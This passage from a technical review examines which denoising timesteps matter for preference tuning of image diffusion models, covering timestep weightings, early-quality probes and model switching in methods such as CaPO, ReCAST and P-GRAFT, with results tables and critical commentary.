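Most of the improvement came from the reference updates. The new sampling made the model worse when used alone and had almost no effect when combined with the other changes. The new weights added about two points, but they are never below one, so they also raise the overall strength of the loss. A comparison with a constant weight of the same average would have shown whether the emphasis on early steps mattered.

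Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found a clearer benefit. Their method, CaPO, needs no human labels. It generates 16 pictures per prompt, scores them with reward models, and converts each score into an estimated chance of beating another picture by the same model. It then trains on pairs of good and bad pictures with the weight

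w = σ(b − log SNR)

This weight is close to one at high noise and falls towards zero as the picture becomes clean. With b = 1.5, it reaches one half at about t = 0.32 in the flow-matching formula. A larger b gives the late steps more weight.

The next table gives win rates against the base model, SDXL, on a general preference score (MPS), a prompt-matching score (VQAscore) and an aesthetic score (VILA). Every run trained on all three scores together.

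| Weighting | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 56.5% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| b = 1.0 | 59.1% | 54.5% | 73.3% |
| b = 1.5 | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| b = 2.0 | 58.6% | 52.6% | 75.2% |

Giving less weight to the late steps helped most on the aesthetic score, which might be expected to depend on those steps. Lee, Li and colleagues note that the weighting also changes the penalty for departing from the base model, so some of the benefit may come from allowing larger changes at late steps. The best b differed for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

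### Six rewards for one small generator

Ma and colleagues varied the weighting much more systematically. They started from one small generator that makes unprompted 32 × 32 pictures and was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each update generates 64 pictures, scores them and compares each score with the average for its group of 16. It then adds random levels of noise to the finished pictures. Training lowers the velocity error on pictures that scored above their group's average and raises it on the others.

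The noise levels used for training are separate from the 20 steps that generate the pictures, so Ma and colleagues could change the weighting without changing the sampler. In TempFlow-GRPO, by contrast, the weights follow the amount of noise that the sampler adds. Ma and colleagues also scaled every loss to the same initial size, to compare the shapes of the weightings and not their overall strength.

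The weightings come from one family, which in this report's numbering is

weight = t^(2(1 − α))

Setting α = 1 gives velocity weights, and α = 0 gives clean-image weights. Negative values put even more weight on the early steps. At α = −3, the weight is t⁸ and over 99% of training draws fall above t = 0.5. Values above 1 put more weight on the late steps.

For each of the six rewards, the table lists the best of seven values of α between −1 and 2. The best value is the one with the highest average, over three runs, of each run's peak validation score.

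| Reward | What it scores | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-A35 | A car, with red in a set region | −1 |
| CLIP | A car, according to CLIP | −1 |
| SimCLR | A car, according to another image network | −1 |
| Mixed | A car, with fine red texture in a set region | −1 |
| Digit7 | A handwritten seven | −0.5 |
| Edge | Edges with the same statistics as in real photographs | 0 |

For four of the rewards, the best α was the lowest in this comparison, so even more weight on the early steps might work better. In a wider comparison, CLIP and Mixed both did best at α = −3. The CLIP reward reached 0.865 there but only 0.387 with clean-image weights. Edge, the reward that depends most on fine detail, had a narrow peak at clean-image weights.

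These results support the idea that rewards for coarse structure benefit from training on early steps and rewards for detail from training on later ones. The exception is Mixed, which also scores fine texture but favoured the early steps as strongly as the rewards for cars alone. This may be because its score is the probability of a car multiplied by a texture score. When a picture has a 10% chance of being a car, raising the texture score by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the reward. At 90%, the same improvement adds 0.18. The generator must therefore learn to draw cars, which is mostly a matter of coarse structure, before better texture can raise the reward much.

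None of the six rewards measures human preference. Ma and colleagues also tried several values of α in text-to-image training with V-GRPO. GenEval scores were highest with clean-image weights. Text rendering started slowly but reached its highest score at α = −1. PickScore's peaks were almost equal at α = −0.5 and with velocity weights, but negative values of α gave higher scores by the end of training. These rankings are tentative because Ma and colleagues ran each setting once and found that results varied considerably between random seeds.

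### Which noise levels learn together

Because one network handles every step, the right weighting also depends on how much training at one noise level helps at another. To first order, an update based on noise level s changes the loss at level t by

−(step size) × (gradient at t · gradient at s)

where the gradient is the direction in which training at that level would move the network's weights. If the two gradients point the same way, both levels improve. If they are at right angles, training one does nothing for the other.

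Ma and colleagues measured the angles between gradients from twelve ranges of noise. They computed the gradients on separate batches of pictures, because shared pictures can make gradients from two noise levels seem to agree. In successful runs with the car rewards, gradients from only a few ranges pointed in similar directions. Gradients aligned across more ranges for Digit7, which rewards something the photographs never contained, and for simulated robots that learned to move from scratch.

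They also subtracted the average gradient and checked whether a batch that pushed the network in an unusual direction at one noise level did the same at another. Across 80 states of the model, the median correlation was 0.19 within the middle noise levels and 0.18 within the low ones, but only 0.01 between high and low noise. This fits the earlier suggestion that training carries over best between neighbouring levels.

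However, more agreement between noise levels isn't always better. With clean-image weights, the Auto-A35 and SimCLR runs eventually deteriorated while their agreement rose. The CLIP run also deteriorated, but its agreement fell.

### The behavioural-gap hypothesis

Ma and colleagues propose, based on these results, that the best weighting depends on the gap between what the model produces now and what earns a high reward, not on the reward alone. They call this the behavioural-gap hypothesis. It is plausible in theory because the ideal correction to an unfinished image depends on which pictures the current model would make from it. For the same reward, it could therefore be best to emphasise early timesteps when training a model that rarely draws cars and late timesteps when training one that always does.

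The comparison between Digit7 and the car rewards changes both the reward and the model's starting distance from it. The cleanest test would keep one reward and start from several models at different distances from it. Ma and colleagues did test the prediction that if the gap shrinks from coarse to fine during training, the weighting should move from high noise to low noise. They raised α gradually, over updates 160 to 260 of 800 for CLIP and Mixed and updates 200 to 400 for Digit7.

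| Reward | Best fixed α | Score | Changing α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −3 | 0.865 | −3 to 0 | 0.911 |
| Mixed | −3 | 0.908 | −3 to −0.5 | 0.987 |
| Digit7 | 0 | 0.654 | −2 to 1 | 0.690 |

The schedule beat the best fixed α on all three rewards. The result was most striking on Digit7, where velocity weights (α = 1) scored only 0.311 when used from the start of training but were useful once the model had learned the coarse structure. B²-DiffuRL uses the reverse order, training the late steps first.

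These results warrant caution because Ma and colleagues designed the schedules after looking at earlier learning curves, and each score is a run's best result on the images used to track it. Also, a Digit7 schedule with a smaller change in α, from −2 to 0, scored 0.642, slightly below the best fixed α.

A fixed weighting of another shape also came close. For each noise level, Ma and colleagues measured how consistently the pictures in the first batches pushed the network's output in one direction, and gave more weight to the more consistent levels. This weighting reached 0.899 on CLIP and 0.711 in a separate set of Digit7 runs. The schedules therefore show that changing the weighting during training can help, but not that it is necessary. Attempts to update the consistency weights during training had mixed results, and in one version all 33 runs collapsed.

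For robots learning from scratch, schedules that moved towards high noise instead had higher average scores than the best fixed weighting on two tasks, although other batches of runs with fixed weights scored higher still.

### When each reward becomes informative

If the best timestep weighting depends on the reward, a developer who trains on several rewards at once could give each its own weighting. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how much of each reward is decided at each step.

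They start with the pictures that the model makes now, and a second distribution in which each picture's probability is multiplied by its reward. They add the same amount of noise to both and measure how easy the two are to tell apart, using a relative of the KL divergence called the Rényi divergence. For the version they used in training (order 2), this discriminability works out as

D(t) = log(1 + Var(V) / m²)

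where V is the expected final reward of a picture at noise level t, and m is the average reward. At pure noise every picture has the same expected reward, so D is zero. It reaches its maximum at the finished picture. Adding noise can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so D never falls during denoising.

The discriminability gain of a step is the amount by which D rises. The gains add up to D at the finished picture, because D starts at zero and the intermediate values cancel, as in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is log 2, or about 0.69. If at some noise level half the pictures have an expected reward of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, then D is log 1.36, or about 0.31, and the remaining 0.39 comes from later steps. When rewards vary little, the gain is proportional to the variance that a step settles. In the two-feature example, nearly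 all the gain for a layout reward would therefore come early, and most of the gain for a texture reward would come later.

Estimating this directly from pictures made by the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, failed because the curves were jagged even with 16 times as much sampling. Chen and colleagues instead took pictures from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, added noise to them, and had Stable Diffusion finish each noisy picture 16 times. They calculated the gain at a step as the drop in the logarithm of the average score when the noise rises by one step. A second strong generator, Nano Banana Pro, gave similar curves.

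This substitute measures something slightly different from the quantity in the theory, because a score drops only if noise removes a quality that Stable Diffusion cannot restore by itself. The curve therefore reflects both when the reward is decided and how much weaker the base model is than GPT Image 1.5. After training, the total gain over four rewards fell from 3.24 to 0.11, because the tuned model could restore nearly all of the score from any noise level. This dependence on the model is roughly what the behavioural-gap hypothesis would suggest.

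For the base model, the gains for GenEval, text rendering and ImageReward were concentrated towards the noisy end. The curves for CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score were nearly flat. GenEval's early peak makes sense, since object counts and positions are coarse structure. The early gains in text rendering are more surprising, because letters are small. The base model may be able to sharpen letters that are already in place but not to recover the right words once noise has hidden them.

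With order 2, the aesthetic curve's small peak lies near the noisy end, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' initial intuition that an aesthetic reward provides little information until the picture is almost clean. The peak moves to the clean end only for orders below 1, which they did not use for training. The early peak agrees with the results for CaPO, and with those for LPO, where training on the earliest quarter of the steps raised the aesthetic score most. Aesthetic predictors may respond largely to lighting, colour and composition, which settle early.

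### Giving each reward its own schedule

ReCAST turns the curves into weights under two constraints. Each reward keeps the total weight the developer chose for it, and every step has the same total weight. Because only the mix of rewards changes from step to step, ReCAST does not test whether early steps should get more training overall.

The second constraint also means that a reward's weights depend on the other rewards. For example, a trajectory could have two steps and two rewards with equal budgets. Reward A gets 90% of its gain at the early step, while reward B gets half at each. The method gives A 69% of its weight early and 31% late. Because both steps must have the same total weight, B gets 31% early and 69% late, even though its own gain is the same at both steps.

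Chen and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore together. They then added a fourth reward, either text rendering or GenEval, and compared ReCAST with constant weights. Five budgets and three random seeds gave 15 matched pairs of runs for each fourth reward.

| Score | Text: constant | Text: ReCAST | Pairs won | GenEval: constant | GenEval: ReCAST | Pairs won |
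|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 of 15 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7 of 15 |
| CLIPScore | 0.313 | 0.320 | 13 of 15 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 6 of 15 |
| HPSv2 | 0.288 | 0.303 | 12 of 15 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 5 of 15 |
| PickScore | 0.888 | 0.899 | 15 of 15 | 0.911 | 0.908 | 6 of 15 |
| Fourth reward | 0.893 | 0.900 | 9 of 15 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 9 of 15 |

With text rendering, ReCAST improved the total by 0.053, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.049. ReCAST won 11 of the 15 pairs, but the pairs come from only three seeds, so this is weaker evidence than 11 wins in 15 independent pairs would be. With GenEval, the two methods tied on the training rewards.

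GenEval, which has one of the sharpest peaks, did not benefit from the reweighting, and in the text-rendering runs the clearest gains were on the three rewards with flatter curves. If timing were the main reason for the improvement, sharply peaked rewards should have benefited most. Perhaps the three flatter rewards did better because text rendering took up less of the weight at late steps.

ReCAST did better on scores that were not used in training. Its average score was higher on four other reward models in both settings, and it won 11 to 13 of 15 pairs with text rendering and 9 or 10 with GenEval. A language model that compared pictures from the text-rendering runs chose ReCAST's 57% of the time. With GenEval, constant weights had lowered three of the four reward-model scores below the untuned model's, and ReCAST recovered some or all of the loss. Varying the mix of rewards may therefore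 limit reward hacking even when it does not raise the training rewards.

In one seed of the text-rendering experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the requirement that every step have the same total weight, which let the informative steps take more of it. The average total score was 2.905, slightly worse than the 2.936 of the full method, which keeps the steps equal. Constant weights scored 2.837. They did not train with reversed or shuffled curves, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from weighting each reward at the right steps or merely from varying the mix.

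### Finding a weighting by trial

Since no weighting suits every reward, a developer can try several. Ma and colleagues started four runs with α between −2 and 1, dropped the worse two after 200 updates and the worse of the remaining pair after 400, and trained the last one for the full 800. This used half the compute of training all four fully. On the four image rewards they tested, the chosen weighting beat both velocity and clean-image weights, although for CLIP it fell short of the best value found by a full search.

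Short trials can also mislead, because the weighting that gives the fastest learning at first may not be the best one later. Ma and colleagues simulated the same procedure on existing training runs of a robot called Spot. When they made the first cut after 20% of training, the procedure selected a weighting that eventually scored 233. The best weighting scored 314, and the procedure selected it only when the first cut came later.

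## Predicting human preference from half-finished images

Pausing a generator partway and trying to predict the finished picture's score takes much less computation than training a model several times to find the best timesteps. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly to save computing time by abandoning bad images early, and some found that scores are already predictable after about a fifth of the steps. This predictability is weak evidence that preference tuning acts on those steps.

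### Probes and previews

A probe is a small network trained to predict something from a larger network's activations, which are the numbers the larger network computes on the way to its output. The larger network stays frozen, so training the probe does not change that output. Researchers often use probes on language models, for example to test whether activations identify parts of speech. In an image generator, the probe takes activations from an intermediate step and predicts the score that a reward model will give the finished image.

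An alternative is to decode the clean-image prediction into a blurry preview and score that with an ordinary reward model. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared the two approaches after 20% of the steps, using BLIP-ITM, a network that judges whether a picture matches its caption. BLIP-ITM's scores for the previews had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.52 with its scores for the finished pictures, while a probe reached 0.98. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Guo and colleagues, like Clark and colleagues, attribute the problem to the blur.

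A blurry preview can contain enough information to predict whether the finished image will match its prompt. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generated several images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and took pairs in which GenEval's detector accepted one finished picture and rejected the other. It then tested whether models could pick the accepted one from the previews at step 8 of 40. ImageReward was right 48% to 61% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, where guessing gives 50%. A general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether there are exactly four bananas, was right 86% of the time on counting and 87% on position, but only 57% on matching colours to objects. Even with finished pictures, ImageReward was right only 72% of the time on counting and 66% on position.

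Yet ImageReward's preview scores can help identify which images it will score highly when finished. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) starts eight images per prompt and, after 25% of the steps, drops the four with the lowest preview scores. The image that would have had the highest final score survives about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is compatible with the results from Fan and colleagues because the two experiments test different predictions. ImageReward can score a preview and its finished image consistently even if it miscounts the bananas in both.

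### Reading the layout from activations

Guo and colleagues' probe, Probe-Select, reads a layer in which the outlines of objects appear early and then change slowly. To train it, they generated five images for each of 100,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and recorded the activations during generation. They did this with four generators and trained a separate probe for each of eight automatic scores. One loss trains the probe to rank images in the same order as their final scores. A second loss ties the probe's summary of each image to an encoding of its prompt.

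The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and final scores after 10%, 20% and 30% of the steps.

| Score predicted | SD 2: 10% | SD 2: 20% | SD 2: 30% | SD 3.5 Large: 10% | SD 3.5 Large: 20% | SD 3.5 Large: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
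| Aesthetic score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The correlations hardly change between 20% and 60% of the steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower correlations for scores such as HPSv2.1 partly to fine textures, which form later, and partly to near-ties between images. If textures were the main reason, the correlation should rise as they form, but for HPSv2.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large it was still 0.78 at 60%. More likely causes are the near-ties or the probe itself, which receives a compressed version of a single layer.

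Probe-Select can save computing time by running five images for 20% of the steps and finishing only the most promising one. Compared with finishing all five, this costs

0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36

or 36% as much. (It is still 1.8 times the cost of generating a single image without any selection.) On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average ImageReward was 1.14 without selection and 1.83 for the selected images.

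This gain is surprisingly large. When Guimarães and Perona finished four images per prompt with the same generator and kept the one with the highest ImageReward, the average score rose only from 1.045 to 1.336. A perfect choice among five should do only slightly better. They used GenEval prompts instead of photo captions, which may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues' own results are also hard to reconcile with each other. On FLUX.1-dev, selecting one image out of five gave an average of 1.79, while selecting one out of ten in a separate test gave about 1.36, although choosing from more images should give a better result. The probe evidently helps to pick better images, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

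### Following the prompt's words in the picture

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a picture's final ImageReward from its early cross-attention maps, which record how strongly the image generator links each word of the prompt to each part of the picture. In their examples, an object usually comes out well when the early map for its word is concentrated in one place, and is often distorted or missing when the map is scattered. They trained the network on pictures from 15,000 MS-COCO prompts and tested it on 5,000 others.

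With 25 steps on FLUX.1-dev, the Spearman correlation was 0.52 at step 1, 0.76 at step 5, 0.79 at step 10 and 0.78 at step 15. It also peaked at step 10 on two other generators, SDXL (0.76) and Qwen-Image (0.72). But the peak is very shallow. In further tests on FLUX.1-dev, the correlation was 0.77 at step 6 and 0.74 at step 7, so the difference of 0.01 between steps 10 and 15 could easily be noise.

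The picture gets closer to its final form with every step, so its score should become easier to predict. If a probe really does get worse after step 10, that is probably because the attention maps have become less informative, and it would not mean that the preference was decided at step 10.

### Judging pictures through added noise

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to two finished pictures that people have already compared, instead of pausing a generator, and checks whether a model still prefers the one people chose. The model, DiNa-LRM, is a reward model built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It isn't strictly a probe, because training also adjusts the generator's network slightly, but a version with the network frozen was nearly as accurate (70.3% against 71.5%).

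They trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, a collection of human preferences. As in Diffusion-DPO, each pair keeps its label at every noise level. To allow for what the noise hides, the loss assumes that

P(A beats B) = Φ( [r(A) − r(B)] / √(2 · (2t² + 0.01)) )

where r is the model's score for a noisy picture and Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. If A scores 0.2 more than B, A should win 92% of the time at t = 0 but only 55% at t = 0.8. The model can therefore have a slight preference between two very noisy pictures without the loss treating it as a confident judgement.

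DiNa-LRM was most accurate at middle noise levels, between about t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, and less accurate at t = 0.8 and on clean pictures. This peak depends on the network as well as on the pictures, because noise only removes information and an ideal judge would do best on clean pictures. The network learned to remove noise, so its activations may describe a picture best when there is a moderate amount to remove.

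*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generator frozen. It uses diffusion transformers, which process a picture as tokens that each stand for a small patch, and adds 32 extra tokens called registers. In each of the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the registers collect information from the picture and prompt tokens and carry it to the next block. The picture and prompt tokens take nothing from the registers, so the generator's output doesn't change. A small network then turns the registers into a score.

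Feng and colleagues trained the registers on rankings by HPSv3 and ImageReward, but tested them on 54,170 human-labelled pairs from four datasets. The table compares the accuracy of models that scored very noisy pictures (t = 0.8) with that of models that scored the clean pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Pictures scored | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | clean | 74.8% |
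| HPSv2 | clean | 70.1% |
| PickScore | clean | 69.5% |
| Registers | t = 0.8 | 68.3% |
| DiNa-LRM | t = 0.8 | 66.5% |
| ImageReward | clean | 65.3% |
| Diffusion Probe (rebuilt on SD 3 Medium) | t = 0.8 | 65.0% |
| LPO's reward model (SD 1.5 version) | t = 0.8 | 56.4% |

At this noise level, the registers kept about three-quarters of HPSv3's margin over guessing and were more accurate than ImageReward on clean pictures. On FLUX.1-dev, they reached 70.0% accuracy. In the two-feature example, one can guess the layout correctly 84% of the time at t = 0.8 but the texture only 55%, so the registers probably rely mostly on coarse structure.

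Feng and colleagues' sampler takes 18 of its 42 steps before the noise level falls to t = 0.8. Under the common schedule that takes smaller steps at high noise, an image 20% of the way through its steps is still at about t = 0.92. Accuracy measured 20% of the way through the steps and accuracy measured at t = 0.8 can therefore come from quite different moments in generation.

### Easy prompts and hard prompts

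A probe's predictions can correlate highly with preference scores just because some prompts are easier than others. Almost any starting noise may give a good picture of a cat on a sofa, while a prompt with six objects usually goes wrong. A probe that detected only prompt difficulty would predict scores well across prompts but couldn't help choose between two images from the same prompt. If differences between prompts account for 64% of the variance in scores, predicting each prompt's average score gives a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 without using the unfinished image.

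Cui and colleagues calculated their correlations across all the test images, which they selected to cover a wide range of quality. Both choices tend to raise correlations. The gains were small in a stricter test, choosing between starting points for the same prompt. When their probe picked one of ten SDXL images at step 5, the average ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82. On FLUX.1-dev it rose from 1.02 to 1.06. In Guimarães and Perona's experiment, keeping the best of only four finished SDXL images raised the average from 0.431 to 1.098. The two experiments used different prompts, but the gap between their gains is so large that much of the probe's correlation of 0.73 on SDXL at step 5 probably came from differences between prompts.

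Probe-Select is harder to assess because Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated correlations within prompts. Several details suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. The probe for ImageReward receives the prompt as an input, and the ranking loss compares images across a batch of 480. Without the loss that ties the probe to the prompt, the correlation with ImageReward on FLUX.1-dev fell from 0.99 to 0.66. Guo and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the probe needs information about the prompt's meaning to score the image, but the same drop would occur if the probe had been using the prompt to estimate how difficult the prompt is.

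On the other hand, prompt difficulty alone could produce a correlation of 0.99 only if it explained about 98% of the variance. Choosing between images for one prompt would then hardly change the scores, but Probe-Select's choices raised them considerably. Ranking each caption's five images separately and averaging the correlations would show how well the probe distinguishes between images of the same caption.

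Both pictures in a human-labelled pair have the same prompt, so prompt difficulty can't explain the accuracy of the registers or DiNa-LRM on those pairs. It also can't explain the results on Fan and colleagues' pairs or the 80% survival rate in Guimarães and Perona's test. These results are the better evidence that an unfinished image already contains information about its final quality.

### Differences from real generation and real people

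Another weakness of the tests on human-labelled pairs is that they add noise to finished images instead of using unfinished images from real generation. The two would look the same with a perfect network and a perfect random sampler, but real generators make errors along the way, and a model that has seen only noised copies may misjudge the unfinished images. Some datasets, such as HPDv2, also compare images from different generators, and telling a strong generator from a weak one through noise may be easier than choosing between two images from the same generator. Probe-Select and Diffusion Probe avoid both problems by reading activations during real generation, but they predict automatic scores instead of people's choices.

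ImageReward agreed with people on only 65% of the pairs in the table, so a probe that predicted ImageReward perfectly would still often be wrong about what people prefer. Cui and colleagues report that their probe agreed with human preferences 74% of the time in a user study, although their results for individual prompt types are all higher, ranging from 76% to 83.5%.

Guimarães and Perona tested their early selection with 249 annotators, who judged whether finished pictures matched their prompts. For SDXL, the annotators accepted 53.1% of ordinary images and 68.2% of those chosen as the best of four. When the generator started eight images and pruned them early, with the same generator compute as best-of-four, the annotators accepted 71.3% of the selected images. Guimarães and Perona expect early pruning to improve aesthetic quality less, because it depends more on details that form late.

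### Readable early, learned elsewhere

Even a perfect probe of a base model could not show where preference tuning acts, because the base model has not been tuned. For example, tuning might sharpen the texture of every picture in the last few steps and raise every score by the same amount. A probe at 20% of the steps would then rank the pictures as accurately as before, even though tuning had changed only the last few steps.

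A probe's accuracy also does not show when a picture's score becomes fixed during generation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Probe-Select's correlation with ImageReward rose from 0.29 after 5% of the steps to 0.99 after 20%. With a random sampler, this could mean that the steps in between determined most of the score. But if the sampler is deterministic, the starting noise has already fixed the outcome, and the rise shows only how soon the probe can detect it.

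Fan and colleagues measured separately when the outcome is decided and when it becomes predictable. To find when it is decided, they ran Flow-GRPO's random sampler with ten steps, made six copies of an unfinished image, and gave each copy different noise at one step and the same noise afterwards. The copies' final GenEval verdicts differed far more often when the noise differed at one of the first two steps than at one of steps 4 to 7. This test resembles He and colleagues' branching experiment and has the same limitation, because the sampler adds the most noise at the start.

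Training can also work at steps where the preference is hard to predict. LPO's reward model on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did little better than guessing on human-labelled pairs at t = 0.8, yet LPO got most of its improvement from training at about that noise level and above. A weak signal can still be useful when training averages it over many pairs. In theory, the largest changes should come at the steps where predictions improve fastest, rather than where they are most accurate.

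None of these studies probes the same generator before and after preference tuning. Guimarães and Perona come close, because they ran early pruning on both ordinary SDXL and a version tuned with Diffusion-DPO. Pruning raised the average ImageReward from 0.431 to 1.224 in the ordinary model and from 0.894 to 1.365 in the tuned one. It helped the tuned model less, perhaps because its pictures differ less in quality or because their scores are already close to the maximum. But Guimarães and Perona did not compare how early the scores become predictable in the two models.

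Feng and colleagues tracked the registers' score while they tuned a generator, and it rose together with the HPSv2 score of the finished pictures. But their method uses the registers to guide the tuning, so the register score would be expected to rise. They also report only a single curve for the whole process, which does not show whether the early or the late steps improved.

To compare the base and tuned models directly, researchers would train a separate probe on each, because tuning can change the activations a probe uses. They would start both models from the same noise and prompts, then compare the average predicted score at each noise level and the accuracy within each prompt. If the tuned model's average were higher at an early step, its unfinished images would already be on course to become better pictures. If the averages separated only near the end, the improvement would come from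 the late steps, even if a probe could tell good pictures from bad ones much earlier.

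## Switching models or guiding the sampler partway through generation

To separate the effects of early and late tuning, researchers have switched models partway through generation, so that the tuned model starts a picture and the base model finishes it, or the other way round. Related methods do not change the base model, but steer or select pictures while it is making them.

### Tuned model first, base model last

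The most direct test comes from *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities. They start from a simple method called GRAFT, which generates many pictures per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the model on them in the ordinary way. P-GRAFT (partial GRAFT) applies the same idea to unfinished images:

1. Generate complete pictures with the base model, and save each unfinished image at a chosen switch point.
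2. Score the finished pictures, and keep the unfinished images that led to the best ones.
3. Train only on the noise levels above the switch point, so that the tuned model learns to produce similar unfinished images.
4. To make a new picture, run the tuned model up to the switch point and the base model from there.

The tuning is stored in a LoRA adapter, so switching models only requires turning the adapter off. Any change the training made to the network's behaviour at low noise then cannot directly affect the finished picture.

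The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1,600 prompts, using the prompt-matching score VQAScore (here out of 100) as the reward. In the main experiment, they trained on the best 10 of 100 pictures per prompt. For a reverse test, in which the base model starts and the tuned model finishes, they kept only the best picture of 100. The table includes P-GRAFT results from both settings, with each score's share of the gain from full tuning in brackets.

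| Steps that use the tuned model | Best 10 of 100 | Best 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.87 | 66.32 |
| First quarter | 69.46 (71%) | 68.89 (53%) |
| First half | 71.00 (113%) | 70.97 (95%) |
| First three quarters | 71.94 (139%) | 71.79 (112%) |
| All (GRAFT) | 70.51 (100%) | 71.20 (100%) |
| Last three quarters | not tested | 70.20 (80%) |
| Last half | not tested | 68.05 (35%) |
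| Last quarter | not tested | 67.05 (15%) |

Only the right-hand column allows a fair comparison of the two orders. There, using the tuned model for the first half of the steps gives 95% of the full gain, while using it for the last half gives 35%, so the early half matters more for matching the prompt.

The second quarter of the steps, roughly t = 0.80 to t = 0.62 in the flow-matching formula, adds a little over 40 percentage points whether the tuned model takes over the quarters from first to last or from last to first. The first quarter adds 53 points by itself, but only 20 if the tuned model already runs all the later steps. Tuned later steps can apparently make up for much of what an untuned first quarter leaves undone, which may be one reason some experiments favour the early steps and others the middle.

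### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

At each switch point, the two orders' shares add up to about 130%. They would add up to 100% only if the early and late steps contributed separately, but both can fix the same problem.

Suppose the early steps place the objects correctly in 50% of pictures with the base model and 75% with the tuned model. The late steps fix 20% of the failures with the base model and 60% with the tuned model. The success rate is 60% with the base model throughout, 80% with a switch in either direction, and 90% with the tuned model throughout. Using the tuned model for either stage alone gives two-thirds of the 30-point gain, so the two shares add up to 133%. They could also add up to less than 100%, if late tuning only helped pictures whose early steps used the tuned model.

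The shares also come from different networks because P-GRAFT trains a new model for each switch point. It is unclear from the description whether the reverse test used the fully tuned model or one trained only on late steps.

### Why the base model may be better at finishing

Tuning only the first three quarters of the steps beat tuning all of them in both settings. Selecting the best finished pictures raises the score by favouring promising unfinished images and by favouring the luckier finishes among pictures that share the same unfinished image. P-GRAFT uses only the first effect, so with perfect training it could equal GRAFT but not beat it. The extra gain must come from a weakness in how GRAFT learns the late steps.

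The researchers explain this as a trade-off between variance and bias. If the switch comes early, the final score is a noisy label for the unfinished image, because many later steps can still change the outcome. But the distribution the network must learn is simpler at high noise, where every picture looks nearly like Gaussian noise. The researchers measure the squared distance between the ideal denoiser and one for pure Gaussian noise, and prove that its total over the levels noisier than about t = 0.72 is at most 16% of its total over the cleaner levels.

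This shows that the early steps are easier to learn from scratch. But tuning starts from a model that can already denoise and only has to learn a change, which could be simple even where the full distribution is complicated. Another possible explanation is that P-GRAFT concentrates its training on fewer noise levels, so each gets more updates. This could be checked by turning off the fully tuned model's adapter for the last quarter of the steps. If the score rose above 71.20, the late tuned steps would be lowering it; if not, the benefit would come from concentrating the training.

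### The best switch point depends on the reward

To see when the outcome is determined, the researchers completed the same partly generated image several times and measured how much the scores still varied. For VQAScore, 59% of the variance was determined after the first quarter of the steps, 80% after half and 90% after three quarters.

They also tuned a generator of small molecules, with a reward of 1 for a stable molecule and 0 for an unstable one. Only 2% of the variance was settled halfway through generation, and 37% after three quarters. Tuning the first half therefore left the share of stable molecules at 90.5%, while tuning the first three quarters raised it to 92.6%. Full tuning reached only 90.8%, even with nine times as many samples, which suggests that the final steps were hard to learn in this case too.

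P-GRAFT's image results therefore apply to rewards that are determined early in generation, such as prompt matching. On GenEval prompts, tuning the first quarter alone gave 94% of the full gain in VQAScore. A reward for sharp texture would probably need a much later switch, or the reverse order. VQAScore hardly measures texture, so the 15% share for the last quarter is weak evidence about such a reward.

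P-GRAFT's order is a good choice for someone who wants better composition but likes the base model's finish. The base model draws the fine detail, so a biased reward model is less likely to cause the smooth surfaces that Shen and colleagues observed after late training. Someone who wants new textures on familiar layouts could try the opposite order with a reward for finish, although the P-GRAFT experiments did not test this.

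### Base model first, to keep diversity

Tuning also tends to make a model's pictures more alike. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) found that the range of images a model produces shrinks steadily during training with GRPO, the family of methods that includes Flow-GRPO. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that if training only maximises the average reward, the ideal model draws the single highest-scoring picture every time. In one of their examples, SDXL draws an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn in various poses and settings, but after tuning with DRaFT on PickScore, the same starting noises all lead to much the same scene.

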